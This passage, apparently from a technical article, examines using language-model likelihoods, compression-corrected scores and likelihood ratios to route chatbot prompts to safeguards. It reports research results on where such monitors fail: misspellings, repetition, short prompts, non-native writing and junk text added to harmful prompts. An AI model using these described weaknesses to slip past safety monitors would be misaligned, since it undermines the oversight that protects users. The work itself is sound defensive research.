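The score has no parameters to tune, but the choice of compressor matters. These results come from FLIF, the newest of the three formats tested. With PNG, Glow's AUROC for SVHN was 0.787. When Glow was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on detecting MNIST digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

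Goodier and Campbell (2023) found the same confound in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images (*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*). When little noise is added, the model's error depends mostly on how complex the image is. They therefore measured complexity by the error at low noise levels instead of with a compressor, and subtracted the error over all levels from it. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, this raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST from 0.784 to 1.000. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.964 at best.

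### When only the meaning differs

CIFAR-100 holds small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into a hundred classes. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.483 for telling the two collections apart, so they are almost equally complex and the correction has little to remove. With PixelCNN++, S reached only 0.535, so without a difference in complexity, the likelihood held almost no information about what the photographs showed.

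Glow's higher score of 0.736 is probably due in part to which images it had trained on, because Serrà and colleagues used its training images as the ordinary group. Even CIFAR-10's unseen test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against that group. The two datasets also share some kinds of animals and vehicles, so a perfect score is impossible. But this overlap cannot explain the score of 0.535, because a classifier-based method trained on examples of outliers reached 0.933 on the same pair.

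Many decisions about safeguards resemble the CIFAR-100 case. If the earlier blood test and virus questions are equally complex, correcting for complexity would leave their scores about as close as before.

### What dividing by length repairs

Perplexity adjusts for length by averaging over tokens. But the first tokens of a text are harder to predict because little comes before them, and they make up a larger share of a short text.

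Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how perplexity varies with length, using GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,786 texts from well-rated Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values became fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3 and the 10-token sentence after it had 187.9. The two together had a perplexity of 60.6, compared with the roughly 107 they would have had if neither sentence helped to predict the other.

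A router with one cut-off for all lengths will therefore flag short messages too often, and a plea for help may be only a few words long. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes comparing each text only with others of the same length. A builder can do this by setting a separate cut-off for each range of lengths. Separate cut-offs do not correct for position, however, and the first sentence of a paragraph tends to have a higher perplexity than the ones after it.

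Averaging creates a different problem for long text, which can have a low perplexity even when it contains nonsense. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short, fluent Chinese sentence whose perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85 after a long string of nonsense words was added to the front.

The unit of length also matters. Because tokenizers split text differently, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) converts a model's probabilities into the number of bits needed to encode a text and divides by the text's size in bytes. This makes scores comparable across models, but not across languages. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi letter three. If each letter were equally hard to predict, a Hindi text would have a third of the score of an English one.

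### Spelling, repetition and code

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what changes perplexity, using three sentences scored with GPT-2.

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

Reversing the meaning raised the perplexity by a factor of 1.7, while adding one letter raised it by a factor of 7.6. In a long prompt, averaging would dilute the change. Missing punctuation can have a similar effect, and many people end chat messages without a full stop. When Wang, Deng and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each of their Wikipedia texts, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280.

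Unusual vocabulary raises the score even when a text's structure stays the same. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), replacing the ordinary words in logic problems with invented ones raised the perplexity from about 10 to about 30. Drug names or local slang could raise a prompt's score in the same way.

Even when a change of meaning raises perplexity, much of the increase can come from words other than those that changed the meaning. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". In several of its tests, the words that made the difference accounted for at most about half of the gap in perplexity.

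Repetition, unlike misspelling, lowers perplexity. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text twelve times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84. A few extreme texts inflated the starting average, but perplexity fell for every text. Newer models show the same tendency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of texts with OLMo2-13B. A text made of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an odd use of the word "carrot" had the highest.

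Code repeats keywords, variable names and indentation. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) found that the compressor gzip shrinks code more than ordinary language. Code is often also easier to predict for a language model trained on both, so a harmful program can have a lower perplexity than a harmless letter. In mathematics, the digits decide the answer and are often hard to predict, while the phrases around them are routine, but averaging gives every token the same weight. According to *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026), perplexity in code and mathematics prompts reflects linguistic predictability, not importance to the task.

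Web addresses can contain strings that no model can predict. A random 11-character video identifier drawn from 64 possible characters carries 66 bits of information. Suppose someone adds one to a 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 20, and the tokenizer splits it into eight tokens. Even under a perfect model of such identifiers, the perplexity rises to about 44, whether the link leads to a cooking lesson or to something harmful.

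### One prompt worked through

Applying Serrà and colleagues' score to text requires both terms to be in the same unit, such as bits per byte. Suppose a prompt has 400 bytes and 100 tokens, with a perplexity of 30. The model needs 100 × log₂ 30, or 491 bits, to encode the prompt, which is 1.23 bits per byte. The compressor zlib reduces it to 224 bytes, or 1,792 bits, which is 4.48 bits per byte. The score S is therefore 1.23 − 4.48, or −3.25.

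The table compares it with three other prompts. The model's figures are again invented, and so are the compressed sizes of the second and third prompts. The last row uses the earlier fireworks question, which had a likelihood of one in 100,000.

| Prompt | Model, bits per byte | zlib, bits per byte | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.23 | 4.48 | −3.25 |
| Original with misspellings | 1.62 | 4.64 | −3.02 |
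| One phrase repeated for 400 bytes | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.55 |
| How do fireworks work | 0.79 | 9.90 | −9.11 |

The correction works for the repeated phrase, which has the lowest raw score but the highest S. It only partly helps the misspelled version, because a wrong letter adds far more bits under the language model than under zlib. It fails for the short question because there is almost nothing to compress, and zlib's fixed overhead expands the text from 21 bytes to 26. *LLMZip* (2023) also cautions that zlib may be poorly suited to small samples. A router using this score would again need length-specific cut-offs, this time because the score makes short prompts look too familiar.

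All four values are negative because a language model predicts text much better than zlib does. Serrà and colleagues suggested flagging any input with S above zero. For text, that rule would flag almost nothing, so a builder has to set the cut-off using a sample of ordinary prompts.

Early evidence for this kind of correction on text comes from a different task. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) searched texts generated by GPT-2 for memorised passages. Ranking by low perplexity brought up many repetitive strings, such as "I love you" over and over, and 9 of the 100 highly ranked texts inspected were memorised. Ranking by the ratio of log-perplexity to zlib size raised the count to 59. For texts that GPT-2 had generated from snippets of web pages, the same change raised the count from 39 to 67. But *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*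 (2023) found only a marginal gain from a similar ratio with another model.

Compressors and language models can also rank texts differently by complexity. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human texts had a higher average GPT-2 perplexity than machine-written ones (40.0 versus 30.2), but gzip compressed them more, to 54.1% of their original size versus 58.7%. Subtracting compressed size would therefore widen the gap between the two groups and make human writing look even less familiar.

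Another possible correction uses the language model's uncertainty. At each position, the model's probabilities have an entropy, which is the average score the next token would have if the model had generated it. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) compares a text's log-perplexity with the average of these entropies. Subtracting the average entropy from the log-perplexity would allow for places where many continuations are plausible, and it needs no compressor. A misspelling would still stand out, but a repeated phrase would look ordinary because the model gives a high probability to each word that comes next.

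### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of unfair flagging concerns detectors of AI-written text, which often treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test (TOEFL) essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, against about 5% of the American ones. The 18 essays that all seven detectors got wrong had lower perplexity than the rest. After ChatGPT was used to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate fell to 12%.

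That study used small samples, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) returned to the question with a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, and added essays in Czech. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per token.

| Essays | Second-language writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |

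The English result held up, but second-language writers had the higher scores in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict, while grammatical errors make it harder. Czech has many word endings to get wrong, so errors have the larger effect there. The three newer detectors they tested on Czech did not rely on perplexity and showed no systematic bias against second-language writers.

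A router that flags text above a perplexity threshold would wrongly flag different groups more often in Czech and English. Al Ali and colleagues found that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so their averages and standard deviations can be used to estimate how many people would be flagged. A cut-off that flagged 5% of the native Czech essays would flag about 18% of the second-language ones. In English, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the American pupils would flag only about 0.1% of the TOEFL writers. The groups also differ in age and topic, so language background may not explain the whole gap.

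The kind of text can matter more than the writer's background. Czech thesis abstracts averaged 2.34, 0.85 below the native pupils' essays, while the gap between native and second-language pupils was 0.29. A router calibrated on polished prose would flag the writing of many schoolchildren, whatever their first language.

Writing in a language that is rare in the training data raises the score, whoever the writer is. The false flags in Feng and colleagues' Swahili test are the most direct evidence of this in a safety monitor. In *zip2zip* (2025), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model also had a higher perplexity per byte on multilingual web text than on Wikipedia. Dialect writing probably raises the score in two ways, through uncommon words and through spellings that a model trained on standard text will rarely have processed.

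People who write without AI help may also be flagged more often. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives with versions rewritten by three AI systems. The originals had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The router would therefore score a message as more familiar if a chatbot had tidied it up than if the user had described the same problem in their own words.

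## Comparing two language models instead of thresholding one

Serrà and colleagues' correction compares a trained model with a compressor. Replacing the compressor with a second language model gives the strongest form of likelihood routing, because no score can distinguish two known sources better than the ratio of their likelihoods.

### The best test between two known sources

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, in a result now known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_in be the distribution of ordinary inputs and p_out that of an outside source. Consider a test that flags an input x when the ratio

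p_out(x) / p_in(x)

exceeds a cut-off. No other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more inputs from the outside source.

Suppose a service receives only four different messages, and its builder can accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary traffic.

| Message | Share of ordinary traffic | Share of outside source | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| B | 34% | 5% | 0.15 |
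| C | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| D | 1% | 5% | 5 |

Flagging a message adds false alarms equal to its share of ordinary traffic and catches its share of the outside source. The ratio is the number of catches per false alarm, so a builder who must limit false alarms should start with the highest ratio. Flagging C reaches the 5% limit and catches 80% of outside messages. A threshold on raw likelihood starts with the rarest message, D. Flagging D catches only 5% of outside messages, and adding C would exceed the limit.

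Because the ratio is the best score at every rate of false alarms, it also has the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They reach the same rule through Bayes' theorem. If a fraction α of all inputs come from the outside source, the probability that a given input is one of them is

1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × ratio))

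This probability rises with the ratio, so a cut-off on the ratio is equivalent to a cut-off on the probability. The probability also depends on α. If 1% of the service's messages come from outside, a copy of message C has only a 14% chance of being one of them, even though its ratio is 16.

### A guess about unfamiliar inputs

The lemma assumes that both distributions are known. A service can estimate the distribution of its ordinary prompts from its logs, but it has no record of the unfamiliar prompts it may receive. The builder has to use a substitute, which Zhang and Wischik call a proxy, and the lemma's guarantee covers only that proxy. Suppose the outside source in the example sends D 80% of the time and C only 5%. The router that flags C then catches 5% of outside messages, while the threshold on raw likelihood would catch 80% with fewer false alarms.

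Thresholding raw likelihood also involves a proxy, because it ranks inputs the same way as a ratio with a constant p_out. This amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. For text, that means treating unfamiliar prompts as random strings of characters, which few real prompts resemble.

Zhang and Wischik therefore consider the likelihood ratio the principled method, and thresholding one model a special case of it with a poor proxy. They suggest defining the meaningful features of ordinary data as those the proxy lacks. This is a problem for a safety router because features that both models predict equally well cancel in the ratio, even if those features make a prompt dangerous. They leave open which proxies work against many kinds of unfamiliar input.

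### From corrupted copies to a pre-trained model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made their proxy by corrupting the training data. They assume that an input consists of a background and a meaningful part, and that the two are independent:

p(x) = p × p(meaningful part)

The background is the black area around the garment in a picture of clothing, and in text it might be the common words that appear in any document. The team trained one model on the original data and a second of the same design on copies in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20%. This corruption destroys much of the meaning but keeps the background statistics, so both models should predict the background about equally well. Dividing one model's likelihood by the other's should then cancel the background's effect.

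With a PixelCNN-type model trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits from 0.089 to 0.994. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.095 to 0.930. The gain was smaller for bacterial DNA, which, like text, is a sequence of discrete symbols. A model trained on ten classes of bacteria was used to detect sequences from classes discovered later. Its raw likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence and gave an AUROC of 0.626, which the ratio raised to 0.755. New classes that were genetically close to the known ones tended to be harder to detect.

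In these tests, the team chose the amount of corruption using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered after the training bacteria but before the test bacteria. A builder who follows the same procedure needs some unfamiliar examples, although the second model does not train on them.

Randomly corrupted text is a poor guess about what people will send to a chatbot. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a general-purpose language model as the proxy instead, on the grounds that its training data covers a large part of human writing. Their score is

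S(x) = p_pre-trained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

where the second model is the first one after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Fine-tuning should make text like the ordinary data more probable, so familiar text gets a low S and unfamiliar text a high one. Many organisations already have both models and would need no further training. Earlier researchers had tried this ratio with GPT-2 and found it inferior to another method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with larger models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

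### Newsgroups, assistant requests and spam

The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Ordinary text | Unfamiliar text | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts) | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (voice-assistant commands) | Commands about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
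| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | Requests outside the assistant's scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the score of 0.008 to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from film reviews, so their raw likelihoods are almost always lower.

The ratio's perfect score partly reflects how easy these two collections are to separate. Reversing the raw likelihood ranking would give an AUROC of 0.992, and an older method that measures distances between embeddings, without fine-tuning, also reached 1.000. The ratio was compared with raw likelihood, not perplexity, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have come from simply averaging over tokens.

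CLINC150 resembles chat-service traffic more closely, because both groups are short requests to an assistant. A ratio threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-scope requests would also flag 38.4% of the ordinary ones. A competing method that uses the training requests' category labels had an AUROC of 0.982 and would flag 9.2%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues think this method benefits from the dataset's 150 categories. On SNIPS, which had only five ordinary categories, the ratio did better than the competing method (0.993 against 0.978). Model size made little difference, as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.915 on CLINC150.

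The spam tests show the effect of using the wrong proxy. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only and used the original model as the proxy, then repeated the test with a proxy fine-tuned on spam.

| Messages | Raw likelihood | Ratio, pre-trained proxy | Ratio, proxy fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin (emails) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
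| Enron (emails) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| LingSpam (emails) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |

With the pre-trained proxy, raw likelihood beat the ratio on SMS messages and SpamAssassin emails. The AUROCs on SpamAssassin were close, but to catch 95% of the spam, raw likelihood would flag 9.6% of legitimate emails and the ratio 29.6%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that text-message spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, while the SpamAssassin emails contain a lot of technical header data. Neither resembles ordinary language, so the pre-trained model gives both a low probability. Dividing by the fine-tuned model's likelihood then removes much of the signal that raw likelihood uses.

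Fine-tuning the proxy on spam corrected the problem in every collection. But this requires examples of what the router should catch, and one of the main attractions of likelihood routing was that it didn't need them. Trained on the same examples, a support vector machine (a simple type of classifier) reached an AUROC of 0.997 on the SMS messages.

### Questions for a specialist model

The experiment closest to prompt routing tested whether the ratio could identify questions that a specialist model should not answer. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, as the specialist and the original Llama 2 as the proxy. The ordinary questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the unfamiliar ones from SQuAD (questions about encyclopedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

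When the team scored only the question, the 7-billion-parameter MetaMath had an AUROC of 0.97 for PIQA, but 0.21 for SQuAD and 0.13 for BoolQ. The results were similar when the ordinary questions were simpler school mathematics, and when the team used a larger MetaMath. A router that used this score to reject 95% of BoolQ questions would also reject 97% of the mathematics problems.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to short, uninformative questions. That can only be part of the explanation, because an uninformative score would have an AUROC near 0.5, not the 0.13 seen on BoolQ. The reversal may occur because training a model to write good answers doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting questions, in which case the ratio would not be reliably related to the topic. Reversing the ranking would not solve the problem, because it would raise the BoolQ result to 0.87 but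 lower the PIQA result to 0.03.

This is a serious problem for a router, which normally has only the prompt. Even though the model was a mathematics specialist and the unfamiliar questions were off-topic, the score pointed in the wrong direction for two of the three sets.

### Scoring the answer

To address this, the team let the specialist model answer before scoring. Its answers to off-topic questions are often strange. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated that 30 states are 60% of 50, multiplied back, and answered 30. For a SQuAD question, it repeated a single sentence over and over. Text like this should be less typical of the specialist's training data than a worked solution.

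Once an answer exists, the ratio can be computed for the question alone, the answer alone, the two together, or the answer given the question. The last is the ratio for the two together divided by the ratio for the question alone. The table gives AUROCs for three specialist models, each with 7 billion parameters.

| Specialist and unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer | Both together | Answer given question |
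|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, SQuAD | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Law, SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 | below 0.01 |
| Medicine, SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Medicine, BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
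| Medicine, PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Scoring the answer helps the mathematics and law models a great deal, but no single score works best for all three specialists. Scoring the answer given the question works best for mathematics and worst for medicine. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone, the only option that stays above 0.5 in every row, with one exception: its AUROC for SQuAD was 0.496 with the larger MetaMath and school mathematics as the ordinary questions. A builder would have to choose a score for each model, and could do so only by testing on examples of unfamiliar questions.

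The errors also remain large after the repair. For the mathematics model and BoolQ, the best score in the table would still flag 69% of mathematics problems to catch 95% of the off-topic questions.

Earlier work on other tasks also found that whether it is better to score the input or the output varies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a model that summarises BBC articles and one that translates English into French. The perplexity of the summaries was a poor guide to whether an article came from a source other than the BBC, with an AUROC of 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The team did better with embeddings, using the same idea as the likelihood ratio: they subtracted an input's distance to general web text from its distance to the training data. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, this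 method had an AUROC of 0.828 when applied to the article and 0.958 when applied to the summary. For translation, scoring the input usually worked slightly better than scoring the output. The researchers suggest that bad summaries stand out because they look so unlike good ones. For example, their model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Scoring a finished answer also adds a delay, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did not measure. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a typical answer has 300 tokens, the router would hold back a typical reply for six seconds, plus the time both models need to process the text. The user could read the answer as it appears, but then the router might intervene only after a harmful answer was on the screen. If someone needed a crisis response, the system would first spend those six seconds writing an ordinary reply.

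### A guarantee for off-topic responses

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, used response scoring to limit how often a system can give a particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, pairs a capable general model L with a small guide model G, which they train from scratch on text from one field, such as medicine. The general model writes a response y to the prompt x. The system returns it only if

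log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is a cut-off per token. Otherwise the general model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The cut-off has to grow with the length of the response. Suppose the general model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of a medical response and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio of the general model's probability to the guide's is then 2 per token for medical text and 10 per token for off-topic text. A ten-token medical response has a total ratio of 1,024, while a two-token off-topic response has a total ratio of 100. Any fixed cut-off low enough to flag the off-topic response would also flag the medical one, but a per-token cut-off between 2 and 10 separates them.

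The guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. The system can return y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance of writing and accepting y in one attempt cannot exceed that value. With T attempts, the chance is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The guide model scores the response without the prompt, so the prompt does not appear in this expression. An attacker therefore cannot change the limit by rewording the prompt.

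In a test in the medical domain, Emde and colleagues combined Llama 3 8B with a guide model about a fortieth of its size. The best cut-off rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of medical ones. When they capped the probability of every off-topic response in their test set at 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of medical responses. With that cap, its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%.

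The limit applies to each response separately, and an off-topic answer can be worded in a vast number of ways. If there were a million wordings, each with a limit of 10⁻⁵, the limits would add up to 10, and the guarantee would not restrict the chance of getting one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the total for all forbidden responses.

Ignoring the prompt also lets some off-topic answers through. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot's guide model that accepts "Once a year" as an answer about filing a tax report would also accept it as an answer about how often to shower. They add that a guide model with limited understanding may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so although VALID can keep a system on topic, it probably cannot make its answers safe.

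Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*. They reversed the correct answers to medical questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID detected this misinformation with an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.959 for off-topic responses. In their tests, enforcing VALID's guarantee also lowered performance more than Emde and colleagues had reported. With limits of 10⁻⁵, the PubMedQA score was 31.8%, less than half of the earlier figure. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of all valid medical responses before its limits became meaningful.

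The proposed alternative, PRISM, starts from a pre-trained guide model and trains it on both medical and off-topic responses. The version that did best on most tests turns the guide into a classifier that labels a response as medical or not. It had an AUROC of 0.924 on the misinformation and kept the PubMedQA score at 72.4% with the same limits. This version still uses a comparison with the general model's likelihood, but the guide is no longer a language model, and training it requires examples of what to reject. Without this extra training, a pre-trained guide had an AUROC of only 0.264 on off-topic responses, because it can predict text on almost any subject.

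### Reading the prompt and the response together

Some prompts are ambiguous until an answer shows how the model has interpreted them. "How can I kill a child" might come from someone planning violence or from a programmer who wants to stop a child process (a program started by another program). *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and the response as a pair.

PROOD starts from a label, such as "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that do not, along with a response to each. The system embeds each prompt and response, joins the two embeddings, and fits one Gaussian to the pairs that match the label and another to the rest. It scores a new pair by the log of the ratio of the two densities. This is a likelihood ratio computed on embeddings, so it depends more on what the text means than on how predictable its words are.

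Tint added junk text to the harmful instructions in AdvBench. On these prompts, PROOD had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.821 for a similar method that reads only the prompt. Tint suggests that the responses helped because they did not contain the junk text. But the safe prompts came from a different collection, so some of the separation may reflect style. Llama 3 is also trained to refuse harmful requests, and refusals are easy to recognise. If refusals account for much of the gain, PROOD would help least with the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, which are the most important ones for a router to catch.

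OR-Bench is a harder test because it includes harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. PROOD's F1 score on it, averaged over ten categories of harm, was 0.927 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms), while GPT-4 scored 0.911 when used as a classifier.

PROOD also reduces the delay. It updates its score after each token of the response and stops once the estimated probability that the label applies rises above 99% or falls below 1%. It never waits more than 20 tokens, or 0.4 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. If the prompt passes, the system can keep the text already written. But when the score reaches neither threshold within 20 tokens, PROOD treats the prompt as ordinary, so a response that begins harmlessly and becomes dangerous later would pass.

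## Choosing among several safeguards

PROOD estimates whether a single label applies to a prompt, but a service with several safeguards has to choose among them. A comparison router picks the safeguard whose model predicts the prompt best. This works only if the model that predicts the prompt best belongs to the safeguard the prompt needs.

### Likelihood times prior

Let p_k(x) be the likelihood of prompt x under the model for safeguard k. The prior, π_k, is the share of all prompts that need that safeguard, and "no intervention" counts as one of the K safeguards. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, which is the probability that x needs safeguard k:

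P(k | x) = π_k p_k(x) / [π₁ p₁(x) + … + π_K p_K(x)]

The denominator is the same for every safeguard, so the most probable one has the largest product of likelihood and prior.

The earlier example of a comparison router left out the priors. If its message has ten tokens, the log-likelihoods are −21 under the crisis model, −28 under the everyday model and −30 under the refusal model. The message is therefore about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely under the crisis model as under the everyday model. The table shows how the posterior depends on how common crisis messages are. The top row assumes three equally common groups. In the other rows, 1% of prompts need a refusal and the rest, apart from the crisis messages, are everyday requests.

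| Crisis messages in traffic | Posterior, crisis | Posterior, everyday |
|---|---|---|
| One in 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 53% | 47% |
| One in 10,000 | 10% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the everyday group is more probable, although the crisis model predicts the message far better. But missing a crisis is worse than giving a crisis response to someone who doesn't need one. If missing one is 20 times as bad, the crisis response is the better choice whenever the posterior probability of the crisis group exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so this message would still get it. Neither the priors nor how bad each error is can be worked out from the likelihoods. A builder has to estimate the priors from labelled traffic, and they will differ between a coding assistant and a companion app.

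With two safeguards, changing a prior or a cost moves the likelihood-ratio cut-off but doesn't improve how the ratio ranks prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern in chat models. They gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under system prompts (standing instructions from an operator) that stressed different priorities. They measured separately how well each model could tell the two kinds of request apart and how willing it was to refuse in general.

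The system prompts mainly changed willingness to refuse. On the study's scale, where lower numbers mean more refusals, it averaged 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing. The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones varied less, for example from 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering to 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. If that ability stays at 2.35, the change in willingness raises refusals from 73% to 81% of harmful requests and from 4% to 7% of harmless ones. Raising a router's prior for refusal likewise increases refusals of both kinds of request.

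### Experts for domains

*DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied the posterior rule inside a language model. The model had eight experts, which are sets of parameters that each specialise in one source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments or product reviews. During training, each document passed only through the expert for its source. For text from an unknown source, the team computed a posterior for each expert from the words so far and mixed the experts' outputs in those proportions.

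The table compares three priors. The uniform prior treats all eight sources as equally common. The updating prior is a running average of earlier posteriors in which recent text counts for more. The cached prior comes from a sample of about 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text as the test text. The table gives each prior's average perplexity on eight kinds of text that the model had not trained on. Lower perplexity is better.

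| Method | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without experts | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Best single expert for each kind of text | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal mix of all experts | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Posterior weights, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Posterior weights, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Posterior weights, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

For the smallest model, replacing the uniform prior with the cached one helped slightly more than replacing equal weights with posterior weights. The updating prior did almost as well as the cached one, but it relies on neighbouring passages coming from the same source. Consecutive prompts to a chat service come from different people, so a router could use the updating prior only within a conversation.

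Using a single expert gave the worst results, even when it was the best one. A router often has to choose a single behaviour, because a system can't partly deliver a crisis response. The router also has less text to go on. A prompt may have 50 tokens, whereas the model had processed about 100,000 tokens of Reddit comments when it gave the Reddit expert a posterior of about 80%, with most of the rest going to web pages and news.

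More recent routers choose between separately trained language models. *ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) tested log-probabilities for this purpose with five models and four sets of questions on mathematics, code, common sense and general knowledge. Routing by mean log-probability gave a correct answer 65.0% of the time, compared with 35.4% for random routing and 82.7% for an ideal router. Adding small classifiers that use a language model's internal representations raised this to 67.8%.

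Log-probabilities were less useful as estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.36 to 0.47, depending on the model that supplied them, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for the classifiers. A safeguard router would be sensitive to such errors because it has to weigh its probabilities against how much harm a mistake would do. In addition, ScoutRoute tested which model could answer a question, not whether any model should.

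### When one word decides

A computer user who asks "How do I kill this process" wants to stop a frozen program and needs a plain answer. The prompt "How do I kill this person" needs a refusal or a response to possible violence. Suppose a builder has fitted one model to everyday requests, including technical ones, and another to requests that deserve a refusal. The probabilities below are invented.

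| Token | Everyday model | Refusal model | Refusal ÷ everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| do | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
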